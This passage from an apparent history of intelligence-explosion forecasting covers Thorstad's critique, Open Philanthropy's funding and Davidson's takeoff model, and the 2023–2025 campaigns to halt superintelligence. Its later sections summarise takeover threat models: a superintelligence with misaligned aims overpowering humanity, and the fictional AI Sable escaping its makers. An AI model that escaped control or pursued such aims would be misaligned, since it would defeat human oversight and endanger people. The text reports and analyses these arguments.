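Two official or professional reports that autumn were less alarming. One came out in September and was the first from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term project that Eric Horvitz had started after the AAAI panel. The study's panel found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Its report mostly discussed how AI might change transport, health care, schools and jobs in a typical North American city by 2030. Very few of Etzioni's respondents expected superintelligence by then, so Bostrom could have accepted the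 panel's finding without giving up any claim in his book.

The White House published its own report in October. The report described the intelligence explosion, an idea that had spread from the Extropians' email list to government. The White House agreed with the experts it had consulted that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that the prospect should have little influence on current policy. It considered the best preparation to be dealing with existing problems of safety, security and privacy, funding long-term research, and watching for signs of faster progress. Etzioni said that the report had eased some of his worry about the press.

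Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu and earlier a member of the AAAI panel, was blunter, and in 2015 compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yampolskiy quotes a rebuttal that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already spending huge sums to make AI more capable. According to the rebuttal, a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

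The rebuttal works against the part of Ng's joke that makes the danger sound absurd. Ng also argued, more seriously, that the future was too uncertain for anyone to do useful work on the danger yet. Whether he was right depends on whether researchers can find problems worth solving before the machines exist.

Slate Star Codex's blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded to a list of prominent sceptics with a list of leading researchers who took superintelligence seriously. But its writer doubted that there was the kind of controversy that two competing lists suggest.

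### Thorstad's case against the explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad later made the most thorough academic case against the explosion itself. Earlier critics had often denied that machines could be intelligent, or that they would match people soon. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that they may, and attacks the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeded the human level by orders of magnitude. He gives five reasons for doubt:

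1. This is an extraordinary claim, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the program runs only ten times faster.
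4. Growth runs into physical limits, such as the heat that a chip can bear and the size of an atom.
5. Intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Like Nordmann, Thorstad warns against assuming that growth will stay steep because it has been steep so far. A well-known 1960 model of world population fitted past data but predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. The United Nations now expects the population to level off at about 11 billion.

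Thorstad then argues that those who predict an intelligence explosion have not met the burden of proof. Chalmers had supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a modest difference in ability led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

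Bostrom had defended the idea that resistance to improvement falls by pointing to Moore's law. He argued that if capability doubled every eighteen months while researchers' effort stayed roughly constant, each unit of improvement must have become easier. Thorstad replies that the effort did not stay constant. Economists estimate that doubling chip capacity took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

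Thorstad is right about the history, but the correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled 21 to 22 times in that period, so each doubling needed only about 14% more effort than the one before. In the worked example, effort doubles each time. Ten doublings would then take about 28 months instead of 24, and runaway growth would still occur because the system's effort rises faster than the difficulty.

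This reply rests on the assumption that doubling the number of transistors doubles the amount of useful research, which Thorstad denies in his fifth reason. He argues that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings. But the chess scale is logarithmic. A 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in her rating is exponential growth in her odds. Whether intelligence has grown slowly or quickly depends on the scale, and neither side has shown that its scale measures the ability to design better machines. This lack of evidence weakens the defenders' case more, because they are the ones predicting an explosion.

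The bottleneck argument is harder to answer. Chip factories take years to build and some experiments cannot be hurried, so a thousandfold speed-up would require removing every such delay. But even the tenfold speed-up in Thorstad's example would fit a decade of progress into a year. He could fairly say that this was not the singularity he had argued against, though it would still match the definition in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and governments would have about a tenth of the usual time to respond.

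## Open Philanthropy and the funding of takeoff research

Bostrom's model of takeoff had no units, but others tried to put numbers on a takeoff, and several of the best-known attempts came from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that Holden Karnofsky led after his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Many of its staff belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers where they will do the most good. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

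Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, claims to have "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). But MIRI had already existed for fifteen years by then, and Musk gave his $10 million that same year. The claim is more accurate about funding. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in 2024 that more than half of philanthropic spending on AI safety came from Good Ventures. His estimate excludes spending by companies and governments. Still, a donor that supplies most of the grants can enable other people to build careers on questions that interest a few of its staff.

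### Grants to an institute it doubted

Open Philanthropy's four main grants to MIRI came to about $14.6 million:

| Year | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years |
| 2020 | about $7.7 million | 2 years |

Open Philanthropy made the first of these grants "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". It had organised reviews of five papers and results that MIRI considered its best from 2015 and 2016, all in "agent foundations", MIRI's abstract work on how an ideal reasoning machine would behave. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a summary of the grant, technical advisers thought other research had more potential to reduce the danger. They also agreed that MIRI's work was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. But MIRI had been early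 to describe the problem of giving machines the right values, its research might improve, and it was adding to the supply of researchers. MIRI (2016) said the grant was its largest so far.

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for increasing its grant to MIRI. An outstanding machine-learning researcher from outside MIRI had warmly reviewed MIRI's paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved. Open Philanthropy was also supporting more safety researchers elsewhere, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. In 2019 it left the decision to a committee of effective altruists and reported that its view of the basic pros and cons had changed little.

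Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI grew faster than its confidence in the research. They show that it wanted people to work on the danger, but they are poor evidence that it accepted MIRI's view of how an intelligence explosion would unfold. Open Philanthropy also paid for scrutiny of forecasts, giving $100,000 through MIRI to AI Impacts, the group that corrected Armstrong and Sotala's mistake about experts.

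### Muehlhauser checks the old forecasts

Predictions of human-level AI had often failed, giving donors reason to hesitate. Luke Muehlhauser, who moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy in 2015, studied whether those failures justified discounting new forecasts. He read or skimmed several histories of AI and tracked down the original sources of many predictions (Muehlhauser 2016).

He put the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but found that later writers often exaggerated it. A famous 1970 article in Life magazine quotes Marvin Minsky as promising a machine of average human intelligence within three to eight years, which would then educate itself to genius level in a few months. Minsky denied saying this, and the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". The AI pioneer Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any man's work within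 twenty years, but he also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs.

Good comes out of the study less well. By 1970 he had moved his ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years.

The second boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser used contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. The common complaint that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines within a few decades is therefore based largely on predictions by a small group of people in the field's first years.

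Muehlhauser also looked at who had made the forecasts. He counted 65 in the collection, which grew out of the one Armstrong and Sotala had used. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists on mailing lists such as the Extropians', and 23 from people whom the transhumanist Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser listed another 29 as "other", but this is probably a slip for 19, which would match both his total of 65 and his statement that the first three groups made up about 70% of the collection.

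Contractors working with MIRI compiled the original collection of forecasts, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong. Muehlhauser warned that people with different acquaintances might have found quite different forecasts. This weakens Armstrong and Sotala's finding that forecasters favour dates 15 to 25 years away, because the habit may be partly specific to one social circle.

Muehlhauser thought that he might well have believed the optimists if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours in the 1950s or 1960s, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with doubters such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He had expected Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI to be poor but found it largely correct.

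### Davidson's model

In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote a paper for MIRI, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", on whether investment in machine intelligence would bring growing returns. Open Philanthropy published Davidson's report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* in 2023, in which he described his work as similar to Yudkowsky's "but with quantitative predictions".

Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that an organisation would profit from adopting the AI and could do so within a year if it tried. The period Davidson measured therefore begins well before human-level AI and ends roughly where Bostrom's begins.

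Davidson divided a distance by a speed. The distance is the increase in "effective compute" needed to go from training an AI that can do a fifth of the tasks to training one that can do them all. For the largest training run at any time,

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

Doubling software efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Davidson's best guess for the distance was a factor of 10,000, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million was plausible.

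Davidson admitted that his evidence for this was thin. OpenAI had trained the language model GPT-3 with about 300 times as much computation as its predecessor, GPT-2. He guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which would make the factor 90,000. He also extrapolated "heroically" from the relationship between human brain size and IQ, which gave a factor of about 100.

The speed of takeoff depends first on human investment. Davidson assumed that investors and governments would "wake up" once AI could automate about 6% of tasks, and would then spend much more on chips, research and training. In the simple version of his model, the largest training run grows by a factor of about 5 a year at first, and about 2.5 a year later, when developers can no longer divert many more of the world's chips to it.

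AI then speeds things up through a loop:

1. A larger training run produces an AI that can do more tasks.
2. Copies of it take over part of the research on software and chips, and part of the work in the rest of the economy.
3. Software improves, computation becomes cheaper and a richer world spends more on it, which makes the next training run larger still.

Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks in a laboratory. The staff can now spend all their time on the other half, so the laboratory produces at least twice as much. If it can run as many AIs as it likes, output rises further, but only until the human half of the work holds everything up. In Davidson's best guess, automating a fraction *x* of the tasks multiplies output by

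at least 1 / (1 − *x*), and at most 1 / (1 − *x*)³.

Automating 20% of the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, half by between 2 and 8, and three-quarters by between 4 and 64, so most of the acceleration comes late. Both ends of these ranges would become infinite if every task were automated, so the full model also includes equipment and computing experiments that thinking cannot replace. Davidson guessed that with unlimited AGIs but no extra equipment, world output would rise about sixfold and progress in hardware research about a hundredfold. He called the strength of these bottlenecks a "wild guess".

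The estimate changed a great deal as he added these parts:

| What the estimate includes | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple version | about 8 |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | about 12 |
| The automation loop as well | about 5 |
| Uncertainty about the inputs | about 4 |
| The chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work | about 3 |

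The last two rows come from 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The median was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. Davidson then adjusted for what the model left out, such as delays in putting AI to use and sudden jumps in ability. His personal median stayed at three years, but his range widened to between about four months and twenty years.

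### What moves the result

Davidson tested each assumption by moving it from a cautious to an aggressive value. The most important was how much computation it takes to train AGI, followed by how much more computation it takes to automate 100% of cognitive tasks than 20%. The next two were how much faster research goes when twice as many people do it, and how much software improves for a given amount of research.

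His main simulations assumed that training AGI with 2020 software would most likely take about 10^36 calculations. When he lowered this to 10^31, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034. If AGI takes less computation to train, the gap is smaller, and a company can cross it quickly by using a larger share of existing chips.

If the difficulty of AGI stays the same, a wider gap between useful AI and AGI makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and helps with the remaining research. A person who expects a slow takeoff therefore has some reason to expect an early one.

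Davidson spent less time on Good's question of what happens after machines reach human level. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within a year unless people deliberately slowed down. He argued that software was already doubling in quality about once a year and that AGI would provide more than ten times as much research effort.

Whether there is an intelligence explosion depends largely on the returns to software research. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about 1.25 doublings in software quality. If AIs do all the research, and doubling software quality lets the same chips do twice as much of it, each doubling of cumulative research takes about 16% less time than the one before, so progress keeps accelerating. If the figure is 0.9 instead of 1.25, each doubling takes about 7% longer and there is no explosion. The dividing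 line is 1, and Davidson wrote of "massive uncertainty" in the historical data. He had deliberately assumed slower past software progress than most measurements suggested, so the true figure could also be well above 1.25.

Davidson's model is still an improvement on earlier forecasts, because a critic can argue that a particular number in it is too high. Epoch AI programmed the model and built a website, described in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where anybody can enter other values. Kannegieter wrote a review with five arguments for later dates, and Davidson encouraged him to publish it.

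But the numbers can also make the forecast look better informed than it is. Davidson called the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary" and admitted that it would be hard to measure what share of tasks AI can perform. Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 is easier to check. The people who commented on Davidson's drafts were also a fairly close circle. He thanked Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, and credited Carl Shulman, a former MIRI researcher, with many of the core ideas. Two others he thanked, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, later worked on forecasts at the AI Futures Project.

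### Fellows and think tanks

Open Philanthropy also funded organisations that advised governments. In 2019 it gave $55 million to establish CSET at Georgetown. In March 2023 Davidson presented his draft to another grantee, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), as GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* records.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Congress, federal departments and think tanks such as RAND, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million in seed money and that Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors,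 reports in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the report in Fortune. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had one of these fellows. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such salaries. Critics told Politico that a focus on long-term dangers would distract Congress from rules that would restrain companies now, and many saw a conflict of interest.

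They had some grounds for that. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, stressed in a reply reported by The New American that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, which even then had not taken an active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said the fellowship did not exist to promote any particular policy.

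The critics could have a point even if both replies are true, because a donor need not choose the fellows if the people who do choose them share its interests. However, Politico's list of offices shows only who had access to senators, not what the fellows advised or whether anybody listened. The fellows also worked on AI and biotechnology in general, so their presence is almost no evidence that a senator had heard of a takeoff, let alone expected one.

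Politico found a similar arrangement with different donors that December. Microsoft, Google and three other AI companies were supporting an American Association for the Advancement of Science programme that had sent six researchers to Senate offices, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. Open Philanthropy was using a common route into Congress, and the companies had a more direct financial interest in the rules. Later that month Politico reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. This is stronger evidence of influence than a fellowship, because RAND helped write the government document itself.

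### A culture that produces forecasts

Scholars who studied this network asked how its members came to agree. In April 2024 the journal First Monday published two of the most discussed criticisms.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, argued that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into a single community. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a moral priority. The study examined how this community recruits members and produces knowledge through career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It argued mainly that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might read about AI risk on a forum, take career advice from the same network, write a forecast that cites other members, and win a prize that other members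 judge.

The method suits studying how beliefs spread, but it can't show whether the beliefs are wrong, because it doesn't compare the forecasts with what happened or with another community's forecasts. Most academic fields also have their own journals, prizes and patrons, but the criticism is stronger here because one donor provided so much of the money and because nobody can yet test a forecast of takeoff against events.

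In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that might change its views on AI. One of the two first prizes went to Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, who argued from low interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. The prize shows that the community was willing to reward disagreement, but it also absorbed at least one of its critics, since Halperin later worked with Davidson on the 2026 model of explosive growth.

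### The TESCREAL debate

In the other paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the harsher accusation that the wish to build AGI descends from twentieth-century eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians hope to bring about a good singularity, and modern cosmists hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space.

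As evidence of descent from eugenics, Gebru and Torres cited the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was a leading eugenicist and later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They noted that the same people appeared in several of the seven movements and that donors such as Thiel, Tallinn and Moskovitz funded the work. They also cited racist remarks that Bostrom had made on the Extropians' email list in the 1990s, for which he apologised in 2023. Separately, they argued that engineers cannot test a system for safety if nobody has defined what it is supposed to do, and that researchers should build AI for specific tasks.

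The overlap is real, since Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky all met through the Extropians, and Muehlhauser traced more than a quarter of his 65 forecasts to the futurists around such mailing lists. The link from Huxley to the present is weaker, because people can inherit a word or a hope for human improvement without inheriting the rest.

Shared intellectual ancestry also does not determine whether a forecast is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, but that does not make a correlation less sound. Whether software research gives a return above or below 1 depends on facts about software. Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that they were mainly asking why people want AGI and who would benefit, and history does bear on motives. But even on motives, the acronym covers people who seriously disagree, since some want to build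 AGI quickly and others, including Yudkowsky, want nobody to build it.

The sociologist James Hughes, a former head of the World Transhumanist Association, had replied to an earlier version of the thesis in a 2023 essay with Eli Sennesh. They called it a conspiracy theory that turned loose connections between thinkers into a single movement, and objected that it left out the left-wing tradition of writing about technology and human improvement, which includes the British Marxist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal. Hughes was defending his own side, and "conspiracy theory" is too strong for links that the people concerned mostly made in public. The historical objection is better, because if the same hopes appealed to Marxists as well as to Californian libertarians, holding those hopes does not commit anyone to the politics of the donors who now fund them.

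## Campaigns to halt superintelligence, 2023–2025

Until 2022, people who expected an intelligence explosion mostly wrote about it, paid for research on it or hoped to build a safe machine first. In 2023 some of them began asking companies and governments to stop. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023, so people outside the field could see how capable these systems were becoming.

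Five appeals to the public appeared between March 2023 and October 2025:

| Appeal | Sponsor | Who signed | Demand | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | more than 30,000 people | Stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | left out |
| TIME article, March 2023 | none | Yudkowsky alone | Stop all large training runs, everywhere and indefinitely | implied |
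| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | leading AI scientists and company heads | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | left out |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | MIRI | its two authors | An international ban on building superintelligence | described, but not essential to the argument |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | almost 65,000 people | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | left out |

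### Six months

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It proposed that the laboratories use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. The institute had also organised the milder open letter of 2015. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million.

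The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", alongside worries about propaganda and lost jobs. It did not explain how such minds would come about or mention machines that improve machines, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared only in a footnote. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) came a little closer to an intelligence-explosion forecast by assuming that AGI was possible and would arrive "sooner than many expected", but a reader could accept that timeline without believing in a fast takeoff.

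The omission made the letter easy to sign. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that the total later passed 30,000. They included Gary Marcus, a sceptic about language models, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 AAAI panel that doubted an intelligence explosion, also signed. His signature doesn't show that he had changed his mind about the explosion, because signing didn't require him to. Some early signatures were fake, because the letter leaked before its planned release and pranksters added people who had never seen it.

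No major laboratory paused. Elon Musk, one of the most famous signatories, had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month. The institute had mainly hoped that the competing companies would use a pause to coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It accepted that the wider measures it wanted would take longer than six months, but thought the letter could help channel political will towards them.

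### "Shut it all down"

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, which TIME published the day the letter made the news, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

He never used the phrase "intelligence explosion", but he relied on a very similar idea. He asked readers to imagine an alien civilisation thinking at millions of times human speed, which would escape from its computers and might directly build its own molecular machinery. He also wrote that a laboratory could cross a critical threshold without noticing, and that humanity would get only one try. Both warnings are much easier to believe if a machine can quickly go from manageable to overwhelming. He did not argue for that speed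 in the article, so readers who had never heard of Good would have had to take it on trust.

Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down the large computer clusters, track every specialised chip sold and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI. The cap would have to fall as algorithms improved. This follows from Davidson's formula for effective compute, in which better software counts the same as more hardware. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, the cap must also halve every year, and after ten years it would be about a thousandth of its original level. By then the cap would apply to machines that many ordinary firms own, and Yudkowsky did not discuss how anyone would enforce it.

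Most of the argument that followed was about two sentences in which Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Some effective altruists were alarmed. On the movement's forum, one commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* wrote that it was time to take seriously the movement's own warnings against crude utilitarian reasoning. Yudkowsky answered on Twitter that honest political writers admit that laws rest on force.

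That is a fair reply to people who accused him of encouraging private violence, since he was describing how states might enforce a treaty, but it doesn't justify risking nuclear war. Someone could reasonably accept an extra 1% risk of nuclear war to avoid a 90% chance of extinction, but not to avoid a 0.1% chance. The policy therefore requires far more confidence in the forecast than a six-month pause does.

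### One sentence

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) notes that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The preamble explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might help.

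The signatories were far more eminent in AI than those of the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. Peter Norvig, who had told the 2007 Singularity Summit that economic growth showed no sign of accelerating, also signed.

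He could do so consistently because the statement named no cause of extinction. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave reporters a list of possible routes, and Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, mentions one that needs no intelligence explosion, the use of AI to create biological weapons. The statement also called for no specific action, so Sam Altman could sign it and then start training a new model without contradicting himself.

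### From the briefing room to Bletchley

Yudkowsky's article came up at a White House press briefing within a day. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), from 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News told Jean-Pierre that an expert from MIRI expected everyone on Earth to die unless AI development was paused indefinitely. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* records laughter at this point. Doocy asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good, and she answered, "Your delivery, Peter, it's quite something", according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*.

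Yudkowsky had claimed that building superhuman AI would likely result in extinction. Doocy shortened this to the claim that AI development in general would. The press then reported the laughter, including in the headline of Asher's (2023) article in The Independent, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*. The episode shows that a forecast of extinction could reach the briefing room, but it is not evidence that the administration had considered the forecast.

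Senators took the subject more seriously, though they sometimes misunderstood it. At a hearing on 16 May, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman's own 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman did not correct him at length. He proposed that a new agency license the most powerful models and test whether they could copy themselves and escape. In July, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified to the same subcommittee. Amodei focused on the danger that AI would soon help people make biological weapons.

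The British government went furthest. In October, a few days before hosting an international summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence in a speech. He said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of a superintelligence, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration mentioned loss of control but not extinction, superintelligence or machines that improve themselves.

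The one-sentence statement was therefore more useful to officials than the other two 2023 appeals, since a prime minister could quote it without committing himself to anything. By the time the idea in Yudkowsky's article reached the summit's declaration, it no longer included a date, speed or mechanism.

### MIRI gives up on research

MIRI had spent twenty years trying to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. At the end of 2020 it told its supporters that its main recent line of research had largely failed. In early 2023 Yudkowsky went on Bankless, a cryptocurrency show, and gave what MIRI called "a very frank overview" of his views. The TIME article followed in March.

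Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, announced the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI would put policy and public communication first and press for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, while keeping some technical research. It changed course because its leaders thought that nobody would solve the technical problem in time, and because they had found the public more receptive than they expected. Yudkowsky had written in TIME that when people outside the industry first heard about the danger, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build AGI. He considered this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years.

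Yudkowsky grew more pessimistic about research. In the TIME article he had guessed that making superhuman AI safe might take at least thirty years. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes him as no longer believing that civilisation would manage it even with thirty to fifty years of hard work. He thought that universities and their funders could not tell real progress from bogus progress. According to a footnote quoted under the same update on the Effective Altruism Forum, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, preferred that people first make themselves more intelligent and then return to the problem. Vinge had recommended intelligence amplification to NASA in 1993.

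Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, replied to Yudkowsky that if institutions cannot judge such work, policymakers cannot tell whether Yudkowsky is right either. He advised MIRI to use other arguments for slowing down as well, partly because apparent progress on safety in the next few years might discredit an argument based on the difficulty of the problem. The objection is strong, and MIRI's best answer is probably that an official who cannot judge whether a product is safe can still refuse to license it, as drug regulators do. But drug regulators demand evidence about a particular drug, and MIRI was asking governments to stop a whole line of research because of a forecast.

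### The book

The main product of the new strategy was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, which Little, Brown published on 16 September 2025. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Companies do not design an AI system in detail. They grow it by training, and nobody understands what results.
2. Training gives a system aims that are only loosely related to the ones its makers wanted. Evolution shaped people to seek out energy-rich food, and people went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them.
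3. A superintelligence with strange aims would want resources and would have no reason to keep people alive.
4. People would lose any conflict with it.
5. Engineers could not learn from a failure, because the first serious one would kill them.
6. So governments must make sure that nobody builds one.

A long middle section of the book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from the company that made it. The book describes machines that design better machines, but its argument requires only that machines somehow become far more capable than people. Bostrom's earlier version of the argument began with a fast takeoff.

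The change makes the book easier to accept but weakens the fifth step. If abilities rise slowly, engineers will see many machines misbehave while those machines are still too weak to do much damage, and can learn from them. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine Asterisk, complained in her review that the book relied on a sudden jump it did not properly defend. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by arguing that, however gradual the progress, some machine will be the first that could overpower humanity, and tests on weaker machines may not reveal how it will behave. They are right, but the tests are more useful if the gap between the last weak machine and the first dangerous one is small.

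MIRI promoted the book heavily. Soares asked supporters to order it in advance, since early orders help a book onto the bestseller lists, and the publicity included a billboard in San Francisco. Former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry endorsed it. The book became a New York Times bestseller, as Bostrom's had in 2014. Reaching that list takes only thousands of sales, and some of the buyers already agreed with the book's argument.

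Reviewers were sharply divided. The Guardian found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual and to being shut in a room with irritating students trying mushrooms for the first time. In The Atlantic, the science writer Adam Becker called its authors useful idiots, because their warnings helped AI companies present their products as almost unlimited in power. Marche's comparison repeats the old complaint about religion and barely addresses the six steps. Becker's charge is more serious, though it concerns the warning's effect, not its truth.

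### A prohibition that left and right could sign

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

TechCentral.ie's *Experts call for a halt to the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reported that the open letter calling for the halt had more than 850 signatories at the start. The Future of Life Institute later reported almost 65,000. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Other signatories included the physicist Frank Wilczek, who had joined Hawking in a 2014 warning about intelligent machines, and Susan Rice, national security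 adviser to President Obama. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

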